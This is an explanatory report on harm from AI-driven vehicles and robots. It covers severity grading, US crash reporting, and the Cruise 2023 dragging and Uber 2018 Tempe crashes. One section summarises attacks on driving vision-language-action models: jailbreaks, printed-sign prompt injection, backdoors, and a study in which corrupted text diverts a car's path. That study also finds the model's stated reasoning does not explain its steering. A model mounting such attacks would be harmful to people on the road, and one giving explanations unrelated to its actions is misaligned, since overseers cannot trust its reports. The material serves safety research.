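# Physical misuse of AI-driven vehicles and robots: documented cases and how severe the harm was

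## The machines, the kinds of harm and how severity is graded

Physical misuse of AI-driven vehicles and robots means using a machine that moves under software control in a way that goes against its intended purpose or rules, either carelessly or to cause harm. The machines include robotaxis, private cars that steer and brake for their drivers, humanoid and four-legged robots, and smaller household robots. The subject also includes accidents, because they are often the best record of what a machine of a given weight and speed does to a person.

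Some of these machines now run on models that turn camera images and language into plans or movements, so words or a sign in front of the camera can change how the machine moves. Most documented injuries involve machines that were not controlled by a vision-language model, and most of what researchers know about deliberate misuse of model-driven machines comes from experiments in which nobody was hurt.

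Driver assistance can steer and brake a car, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does the whole driving task itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, separates the two using a 0-to-5 scale from the engineering society SAE. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the rule under which companies report crashes, describes a Level 2 system as one that controls steering and speed together but needs a fully engaged driver. It counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, though at Level 3 a human must still be ready to take back control when the system signals.

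### From camera image to movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Software cuts each image into small patches and turns every patch, and every fragment of text, into a list of numbers. A large neural network uses these lists to compute the output one text fragment at a time. Given a photograph of a kitchen and a request to tidy it, a VLM can produce a list of steps, but another program has to turn those steps into motion.

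A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built on a VLM and outputs movements of an arm or gripper for a robot, or a path for a car. Google DeepMind's researchers showed one way to do this in 2023 with a model called RT-2. They divided the range of each robot movement into 256 steps and trained the model to output the step numbers as if they were words. The robot carries out the movement, its cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

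*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) writes the same cycle for a car as (r, τ) = f(v, t). The model f takes camera images v and a text t, and produces a line of written reasoning r and a trajectory τ, the path the car is to follow next. The paper tests Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs published by the chip maker NVIDIA. A typical line of reasoning is that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

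Such a line may not explain the steering, even though it appears to. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted the text input, changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. Sometimes the path shifted a great deal while the reasoning hardly changed. An investigator who finds a sensible sentence in the log after a crash should not assume that it explains what the car did.

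The model is also only one part of the machine. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research, divide a model-driven machine into four layers:

- sensors, motors and power supply
- the operating system and the software that carries messages between parts
- the algorithms that perceive, plan and control, including any VLM or VLA
- cloud services, such as maps, remote diagnostics and software updates

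A flaw in the cloud layer, or in software that every machine runs, is a fleet-wide fault, meaning that it is present in every vehicle or robot at once, unlike a worn brake pad. Feng and colleagues also separate robots from what the field calls embodied AI, meaning systems that use learned perception and planning to act on the world and respond to feedback from it. Many robots follow a fixed program or a person with a remote control, and an injury from one of those is not evidence about models.

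### Three designs

The older way to build driving software uses separate modules. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data, a second module predicts where they will go, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect each module's output, so after a crash they can often establish whether the software missed a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly. However, an early mistake affects the later modules, so the planner cannot brake for something the perception module missed.

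In another arrangement, common in robot research, developers write a small set of commands, such as walking to a named place or picking up an object, and a language model chooses which to call and in what order. Boston Dynamics demonstrated this in 2023 with a four-legged Spot robot that worked as a tour guide. ChatGPT supplied the talk and picked from a few commands for moving, speaking and asking questions. The fixed set of commands limits what a hostile user can make the robot do, but only loosely, because harmless commands can be combined to cause harm. Carrying an object and putting it down can be dangerous, depending on the object and the place. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an instruction with no harmful word in it can still lead to a hazardous movement, which a filter that checks only text will miss.

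The most compact design is a single network that turns camera input into movement, which engineers call end-to-end. It has no hand-written boundary between perceiving and steering, so there is no obvious place to look for an error. A VLA is one kind of end-to-end system, but other end-to-end networks can go from video to steering without handling language. Jailbreaks work through language, so they cannot be used against a car that takes no language input.

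The public has to rely on manufacturers' own descriptions of what their products use. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, from early 2024, that one end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In privately owned cars, that product is driver assistance, despite its name. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, began shipping driver assistance that it calls a VLA in 2025. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, described a system that combines a fast network for fusing camera, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) data, a VLM for unusual scenes that require some understanding of what is happening, and a separate onboard layer that checks the resulting path. Among robot makers, Figure announced Helix, a VLA for its humanoids, in February 2025. Helix has a large VLM that updates several times a second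 and a much smaller network that sends commands to the joints 200 times a second.

These statements describe product lines as of a particular date, so they do not establish which software was running in a given crash. US crash reports seldom help, because companies may claim confidentiality for the automation feature version they enter on NHTSA's form. NVIDIA's publication of Alpamayo shows that a driving VLA exists and that researchers can attack it, but it is not evidence that any particular car on the road uses it.

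### Four kinds of harm

An accident is unintended harm that does not depend on anyone misusing the machine. It can happen when a steering module loses power or when the software mistakes a person for a shadow.

Foreseeable misuse by the user is improper use that a maker could have predicted and should design against. The standard case is the inattentive driver. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, treated a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road as a case of foreseeable misuse. The reasoning was that people perform badly when a task demands too much or too little of them, and watching a car steer itself for an hour demands very little.

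In deliberate misuse by the user, the person in legitimate control wants the machine to do harm or something else its rules forbid. For example, an owner might tell a robot to strike a neighbour. The line between deliberate and foreseeable misuse is not always clear. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to silence an attention alarm acts on purpose but doesn't want a crash. It makes more sense to count this as foreseeable misuse, because it is up to the manufacturer to fix the problem with an alarm that a weight cannot silence.

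In an attack by an outsider, someone with no right to command the machine changes what it does by breaking into it or altering what its sensors pick up. Engineers traditionally call protection against faults "safety" and protection against attackers "security", and different departments often handle the two. Feng and colleagues argue that this split works poorly for machines that move. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can both blind a lidar to an obstacle and lead to the same collision.

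Sorting incidents into the four kinds therefore requires evidence about people as well as machines. Many incident reports describe little beyond the damage, such as a dented bumper, and intent can't be inferred from that. When the record has no information about intent, "accident" is a working assumption.

The vocabulary of attack is mostly borrowed from research on chatbots and computer security:

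- A **jailbreak** is wording that gets a model to do what its safety training makes it refuse, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as a scene in a film. The person who types it is usually the machine's own user.
- A **prompt injection** is an instruction placed in what a model reads or sees, so that the model follows it instead of its user. For a robot or car the carrier can be a printed sign.
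- A **backdoor** is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it.
- A **takeover** is an outsider's gaining command of someone else's machine through a security flaw. It need not involve the model. A weak password on a cloud service will do.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, matches each type of attack to the part of the machine it affects and to a danger in the physical world. For example, a jailbreak of the planning stage may lead a robot to carry out prohibited actions, and a backdoor there may produce malicious plans. The survey's table lists these dangers as possible consequences, not as recorded injuries.

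The same caution applies to the attack success rate, the number that most attack papers put in their abstracts. It is the share of attempts in which an attack produced the behaviour the attacker wanted, so it depends on what the researchers counted as that behaviour. Teymoorianfard and colleagues reached a rate of up to 72 per cent for changing a car's path, using only odd capital letters, scrambled words and typing errors in the text input. They tested this in a simulator on 50 recorded driving scenes. An attempt succeeded if it pushed the car off its proper course by more than a set margin for a sustained stretch, after subtracting the drift that occurred without any attack. They counted collisions separately, and those also rose. In another part of the study, where the model's output did not feed back into the driving, they let the attacker try several corrupted versions of a text and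 counted a success if any one of them worked. This measures what an attacker can achieve with repeated tries, so the rate will be higher than for a single try.

### Grading injuries and grading hazards

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which ranks each injury by its threat to life. The grades are 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximum, almost always fatal). A shallow cut is a 1 and a completely severed aorta is a 6. A patient with three injuries has three grades, and researchers commonly report the highest.

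Engineers designing a car need to grade harm before it happens. The international standard ISO 26262 provides a way to do this for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It grades a hazard by how badly people would be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Brewer and colleagues set out the grades as follows.

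| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
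| 4 | (no such grade) | High probability | (no such grade) |

One method in the standard uses the AIS to assign severity grades. A crash is graded S3 if it would carry more than a 10 per cent chance of an injury at AIS 5 or 6, and S2 if it would carry more than a 10 per cent chance of an injury at AIS 3 or above but does not meet the test for S3. S1 requires more than a 10 per cent chance of any injury. S3 therefore means that a critical injury is reasonably likely if the crash occurs, not just that someone could die, which is true of nearly any moving car.

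Exposure measures how commonly the car is in a situation where a failure would matter, not how likely the part is to fail. Motorway driving therefore scores high even if the part almost never breaks.

The three grades together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development process must be, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The standard provides a lookup table, but for grades above zero, adding the numbers after S, E and C gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough.

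A lane-centring system keeps a car in the middle of its lane. If its control module loses power on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the steering support stops without warning and the car drifts towards a barrier or into another lane. An engineer would probably rate the severity at that speed as S3. Exposure is E4 because motorway driving is routine. If the driver has both hands on the wheel and is watching the road, the correction is easy, which suggests a controllability rating of C1. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

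If the driver is looking at a phone, the same fault at the same speed on the same road causes a drift that is difficult to control, which is rated C3. The sum is then 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

Studies collected by Brewer and colleagues help explain why the grade should move so far. One found that a disengaged driver may need about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a sound or vibration. Others put the time until the driver's attention is properly back on the road nearer to 10 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 21 metres in the first case and 300 in the second. For cars at Levels 4 and 5, Brewer and colleagues assumed C3 throughout, partly because some of those designs have no steering wheel or pedals. The standard gave no clear guidance on which grade to use for these cars.

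Analysts repeat this for many driving situations (Brewer and colleagues used 48 for lane centring) and keep the worst result. A maker that counts phone use at the wheel as foreseeable misuse therefore has to build to a higher safety level than one that assumes drivers will not look at their phones, unless the design keeps them attentive.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driving network can get a scene wrong even when every component works as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such errors. The exposure grade in ISO 26262 is also based on the fault and the dangerous situation coinciding by chance, which isn't the case when an attacker chooses the moment. Both standards are for road vehicles. For robots that work next to people, engineers instead use limits on contact force and pressure.

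### What US crash reports record

The main public record of crashes with automation engaged comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order must report crashes. These are carmakers, developers of driving software, some suppliers, and operators of automated fleets. Drivers, dealers and government bodies do not have to report. A company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

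The order covers a crash if it happened on a public road in the United States and the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the system rejected it.

The amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, loosened several of the duties. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing in which the agency justified the order's burden, compares the old and new rules.

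| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user in the crash | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days; for vulnerable road users, only if a vehicle struck them |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days, for driver assistance and automated driving systems | Five days, for automated driving systems only |
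| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Month without a crash | Company files a report confirming it | Nothing to file |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA defended the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often began only several days after a report, and that companies tend to phone about the worst crashes anyway. It expects the paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. A drop in reports after June 2025, especially for driver assistance, may reflect the amendment rather than fewer crashes.

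In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a May 2026 notice, NHTSA answered fourteen public comments and left the order unchanged. It declined to collect near-misses because of the extra burden, so a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything produces no report. NHTSA said the new thresholds for minor damage are meant to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, but it acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary.

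The form has a field for the highest confirmed or alleged injury severity. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* (2025) gives the categories in use until the amendment. The most severe was "Fatality", followed by "Serious" for injuries that required hospitalisation or emergency treatment, "Moderate" for those for which someone sought other medical treatment, "Minor" for possible injuries that needed no treatment, and "No Injuries Reported". The three middle categories depend on treatment, whereas the AIS measures threat to life. A passenger who goes to the emergency room with a bruise can therefore be in the same category as one with a ruptured spleen.

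The newer form uses different labels. *Report 30270-13372*, an NHTSA report republished by Platform Aeronaut, concerns a Waymo in Phoenix in December 2025 and is labelled "Minor W/ Hospitalization". Under the earlier definitions, a trip to hospital suggested a "Serious" injury. Anyone who combines the two sets of files without recoding them may find a fall in serious injuries that is due only to the change in labels.

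Few cases of severe harm are on record. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study that tried to predict injury severity from 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems, had to merge the moderate, serious and fatal cases into one class because there were so few of them.

A crash report filed with NHTSA does not establish fault, although the most common misreading of these data is that it does. In that Phoenix report, a dog entered the road, the Waymo slowed and moved right to let it pass, and the collision involved a passenger car that had been travelling behind. NHTSA deliberately defines involvement broadly. A vehicle is involved if it physically hits another road user, or if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact. A company has to file whether or not it has verified the facts or agrees with them.

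*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how often automated vehicles involved in crashes struck another vehicle rather than being struck. Jang assembled 2,450 crashes of automated driving systems from the order's files and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an air bag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck (a ratio of 0.121, 95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio was 1.

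The software may still be at fault in some of these crashes. A car that brakes hard for no good reason can cause a rear-end collision, and the ratio would then understate its fault. Jang looked for a sign of this and found none. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones. Jang also had a language model read the operators' written narratives and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the coded damage locations indicated that it was the automated vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the narratives in only 7 of them. Readers who rely on the narratives will probably underestimate how often automated vehicles strike others.

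Tow-aways are also a misleading sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleet operators fetch a car whenever it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is light. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, another republished filing, describes a crash between a stopped Waymo and a passenger car in which no air bags deployed, no injuries were reported, and only the Waymo was towed. The crash went to NHTSA as a five-day report, the class that also covers deaths.

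Raw crash counts cannot be used to rank companies either. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that the figures are not adjusted for fleet size or miles driven. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This bias is worst for driver assistance, because most of the cars are privately owned and the maker may never hear of a crash.

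### Actual and potential severity

The AIS and the injury field on NHTSA's form record actual severity, the harm people suffered. ISO 26262 grades potential severity, the harm that would be reasonably likely if a given hazard led to a crash. The two can differ widely for the same event, and much of the difference is due to luck.

Actual harm can understate the danger of a robotaxi failure because the car may be empty. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the vehicle. Among the crashes in Jang's severity comparison, someone was hurt in 14 per cent of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Jang estimates that the empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the apparent advantage of automated vehicles in injury severity. If an empty car drives into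 a wall, the crash has an actual severity of zero, but a maker that recorded only "no harm" would miss the risk to passengers on later trips.

Potential severity is easy to overstate because one can imagine a death in almost any scene, so an estimate should be tied to a stated machine, speed and distance from people. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. A two-tonne car at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) carries about 169,000 joules, and a 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second carries 35. The robot can still injure someone, with a fast-moving arm or by falling on a child, but a successful jailbreak of the robot is not comparable to one of the car, even if the reported attack success rates are the same. In a simulator, neither causes any actual harm. The potential severity depends on the machine's weight and top speed, who is standing near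 it, and whether a brake, a force limit or a person with a stop button would have cut the movement short.

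## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the street. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that she was badly hurt but survived. This was an accident rather than misuse, because nobody had tampered with the robotaxi or told it to do anything improper. Cruise's software used separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, not a VLM.

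Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's video and sensor logs. Neither firm was disinterested, since Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data it used, and Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview any regulators, and Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's annex. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed to these redactions and to Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. The unredacted pages still contain enough times and speeds to follow the crash closely.

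### The crash second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light changed, both crossed Market Street. On the far side, the woman walked into the crosswalk against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. In this timeline from Exponent, zero is the moment the robotaxi touched her.

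| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan, towards the right-hand lane | 29 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the car 6.55 metres from the point of contact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right, from a peak of 31 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
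| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the movement | Moving |
| +5.8 | The software registers a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop | Moving |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres further on | 0 |

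The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly up to the first impact, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner did not account for how such a collision might affect the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian altogether. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 were available.

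This comparison covers only whether the collision was avoidable. A driver who took 2 seconds to respond to the Nissan's impact would have braked for 0.9 seconds before contact, whereas the robotaxi braked for 0.25 seconds. Exponent acknowledged that earlier braking could have made the collision less severe but did not estimate by how much.

### Why the car moved again

The Cruise software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed. It ordered an emergency stop after some collisions, but could order the car to pull over into the outermost lane after those it rated less severe.

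The software took the woman's position from its tracking data just before impact. By then she was lying in front of the car, and the lidar sensors it used detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, classified the frontal collision as a side collision and triggered the milder response. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the dragging.

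A map error contributed to the dragging. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to move. But the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software did not accept the car's position as a valid place to stop.

Exponent ruled out a failure to recognise a human being as the cause of the dragging. The software did stop classifying the woman as a pedestrian about 0.3 seconds before contact, but when choosing how to respond to a collision, it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. The software was therefore already allowing for the possibility that the car had hit a person. The car moved anyway because the software had wrongly estimated where the person was.

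Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but never identified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because of the wheel mismatch, which the software handled as a vehicle malfunction. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. Cruise had programmed its cars to continue for up to 100 feet, or a whole block, to find somewhere safe to stop.

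When a self-driving car may have hit a person and cannot locate them, it should stay still until someone has checked. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another one, but moving the car can crush someone, which is worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. Cruise's car paused for less than a tenth of a second, so no remote operator or bystander had time to intervene. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

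### Separating the injuries

The Nissan hit the woman, and the robotaxi then hit and dragged her. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault, although they also cited the woman for a traffic violation. The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her once she landed in its lane, but Cruise's software and map caused it to drag her.

Exponent's engineering analysis did not attribute her injuries separately to the three events, but there is some physical evidence about the dragging. A contractor who photographed the scene for Cruise told Quinn Emanuel that there was blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi came to rest, and a trail of blood along its path. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, concluded that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The dragging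 very likely made her injuries worse, but this evidence does not show by how much.

Speed is a poor guide to harm of this kind. The car's kinetic energy during the pullover peaked at only about a sixth of what it had been when the car hit her, but a trapped person cannot get clear, and every further metre can add to the injury. An assessment that grades only the speed of the initial collision will miss this added harm. A crash database with one field for the worst injury will also miss it, because the entry would look much the same whether or not the car had moved again.

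### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's managers learned about the dragging before they briefed the government. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineering director messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew this before that day's meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV.

In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue". The company planned to play a 45-second video, which included the dragging, and then wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting that morning, a poor home internet connection kept interrupting the video, yet no one from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. According to notes from the NHTSA meeting, one official asked whether the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, and the Cruise employee answered yes. The software had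 failed to track the woman once she was under the car. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 p.m. that day.

According to the DMV, Cruise showed only part of the video at their meeting, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees remembered playing the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not establish from the computer records which version the DMV saw.

The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to dispute. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, almost an hour after sending the video, and left out the pullover and the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it did not know about either, but had sent the draft for approval to several people, including the same deputy general counsel. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were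 no updates. It included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after GM had pressed Cruise's chief legal officer to look at the matter.

Cruise gave journalists a worse account than it gave regulators. Its press team prepared a statement that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the woman, not yet knowing that this was false. Senior managers learned the truth by early morning but decided not to correct the company's public account. The press team kept giving out the statement into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a *Forbes* article on October 6, based on what a local politician had said.

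Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. In Cruise's favour, employees had shown the whole video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies on October 3 and discussed the dragging with them. But Quinn Emanuel relied mainly on internal documents and the recollections of Cruise staff. In a November 2024 criminal settlement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. On the written reports, that admission should carry more weight than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

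Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every crash report together with a regulatory lawyer, and that Cruise amend its reports promptly when it learned something new. It also said that handing over a video does not fulfil a company's duty to explain a crash. That is right, because connections can fail, and an official who sees a crash for the first time, on a screen divided among nine cameras, can easily miss what an engineer has already found.

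### The suspension, the recall and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. It had considered grounding the fleet on October 3, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", a very rare combination of circumstances.

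In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, all with the defect, so the fault was clearly fleet-wide. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. An event that a single car would almost certainly never encounter could therefore happen regularly across a large fleet. Cruise wrote that its software update would have kept the car stationary on October 2. It submitted the report on November 2, and NHTSA recorded the recall as of November 7.

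Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The official penalties followed over the next year:

- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement under which Cruise paid $112,500 for withholding information about the crash.
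- In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete crash reports, along with additional reporting duties.
- In November 2024, the criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met its conditions.

These penalties come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its business in San Francisco. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. Cruise never regained its California driverless permits, and GM now uses the technology in driver assistance for private cars.

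### California's rules since April 2026

Until 2026, the California DMV's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the company's fleet, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

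New rules took this further on April 28, 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the California DMV limit the size of a fleet, restrict where and when it drives, or require a person in the car. The DMV can do this immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It made that finding in November 2026 and barred Waymo from state freeways after the company's robotaxis had driven through construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

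The main duties on companies that operate driverless cars are now as follows:

- **Testing.** Before applying to carry the public, a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.
- **Crash reports.** The company must give the DMV the full text of its federal crash reports. This duty will continue on the June 2025 terms even if NHTSA withdraws its order.
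- **Answers to the DMV.** The department can demand video and other data, with a shorter deadline after a death or serious injury. Misleading information in any submission is a ground for suspension, and so is a failure to respond.
- **Emergencies.** Since July 1, 2026, remote staff must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car. When officials close off an area electronically, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.
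- **Traffic violations.** Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The California Assembly's paper points out that the notice carries no specified penalty.

A separate state law, SB 1246, lets local authorities fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The fines can reach $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The Public Utilities Commission's robotaxi requirements still apply, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

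The DMV's rules would make it harder to repeat Cruise's omissions, but they deal less directly with the dragging itself. The DMV can refuse or suspend a permit because of a risk of "exacerbating injury", which fits what happened in San Francisco. But the required data recorder has to keep only the 30 seconds before a collision, and the car's worst decision came almost two seconds after it. Companies must also describe how a car will stop safely if its driving system fails, including by moving out of active lanes where practicable. Moving is the wrong thing to do when someone is under the car, and the article doesn't explicitly require a check first.

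### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Five years earlier, on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk, when the car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, hit her at about 63 km/h. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The crash was not deliberate misuse either, and Uber's system did not use a VLM.

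The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

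The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second in such situations, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that time and sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

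Braking immediately would not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much less violent. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, travelling at about 19 metres per second, and the system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. The formula v² = 19² − 2 × 7 × 22 gives an impact speed of about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h. Any delay in the brakes would raise that speed, though probably not close to 63 km/h. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

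The operator was supposed to make up for these limits but had been streaming a television programme on a phone, and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators inadequately, and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The operator's inattention was foreseeable misuse in the broad sense, but it was also a failure of the only safeguard Uber had left for an emergency.

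Engineers had programmed Uber's software to delay braking so the car wouldn't brake needlessly, and Cruise's software to move the car so it wouldn't block traffic. Both choices were meant to avoid a more common nuisance, but they were wrong when a person was in danger. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The Uber car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

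## Driver misuse of Tesla's driver assistance

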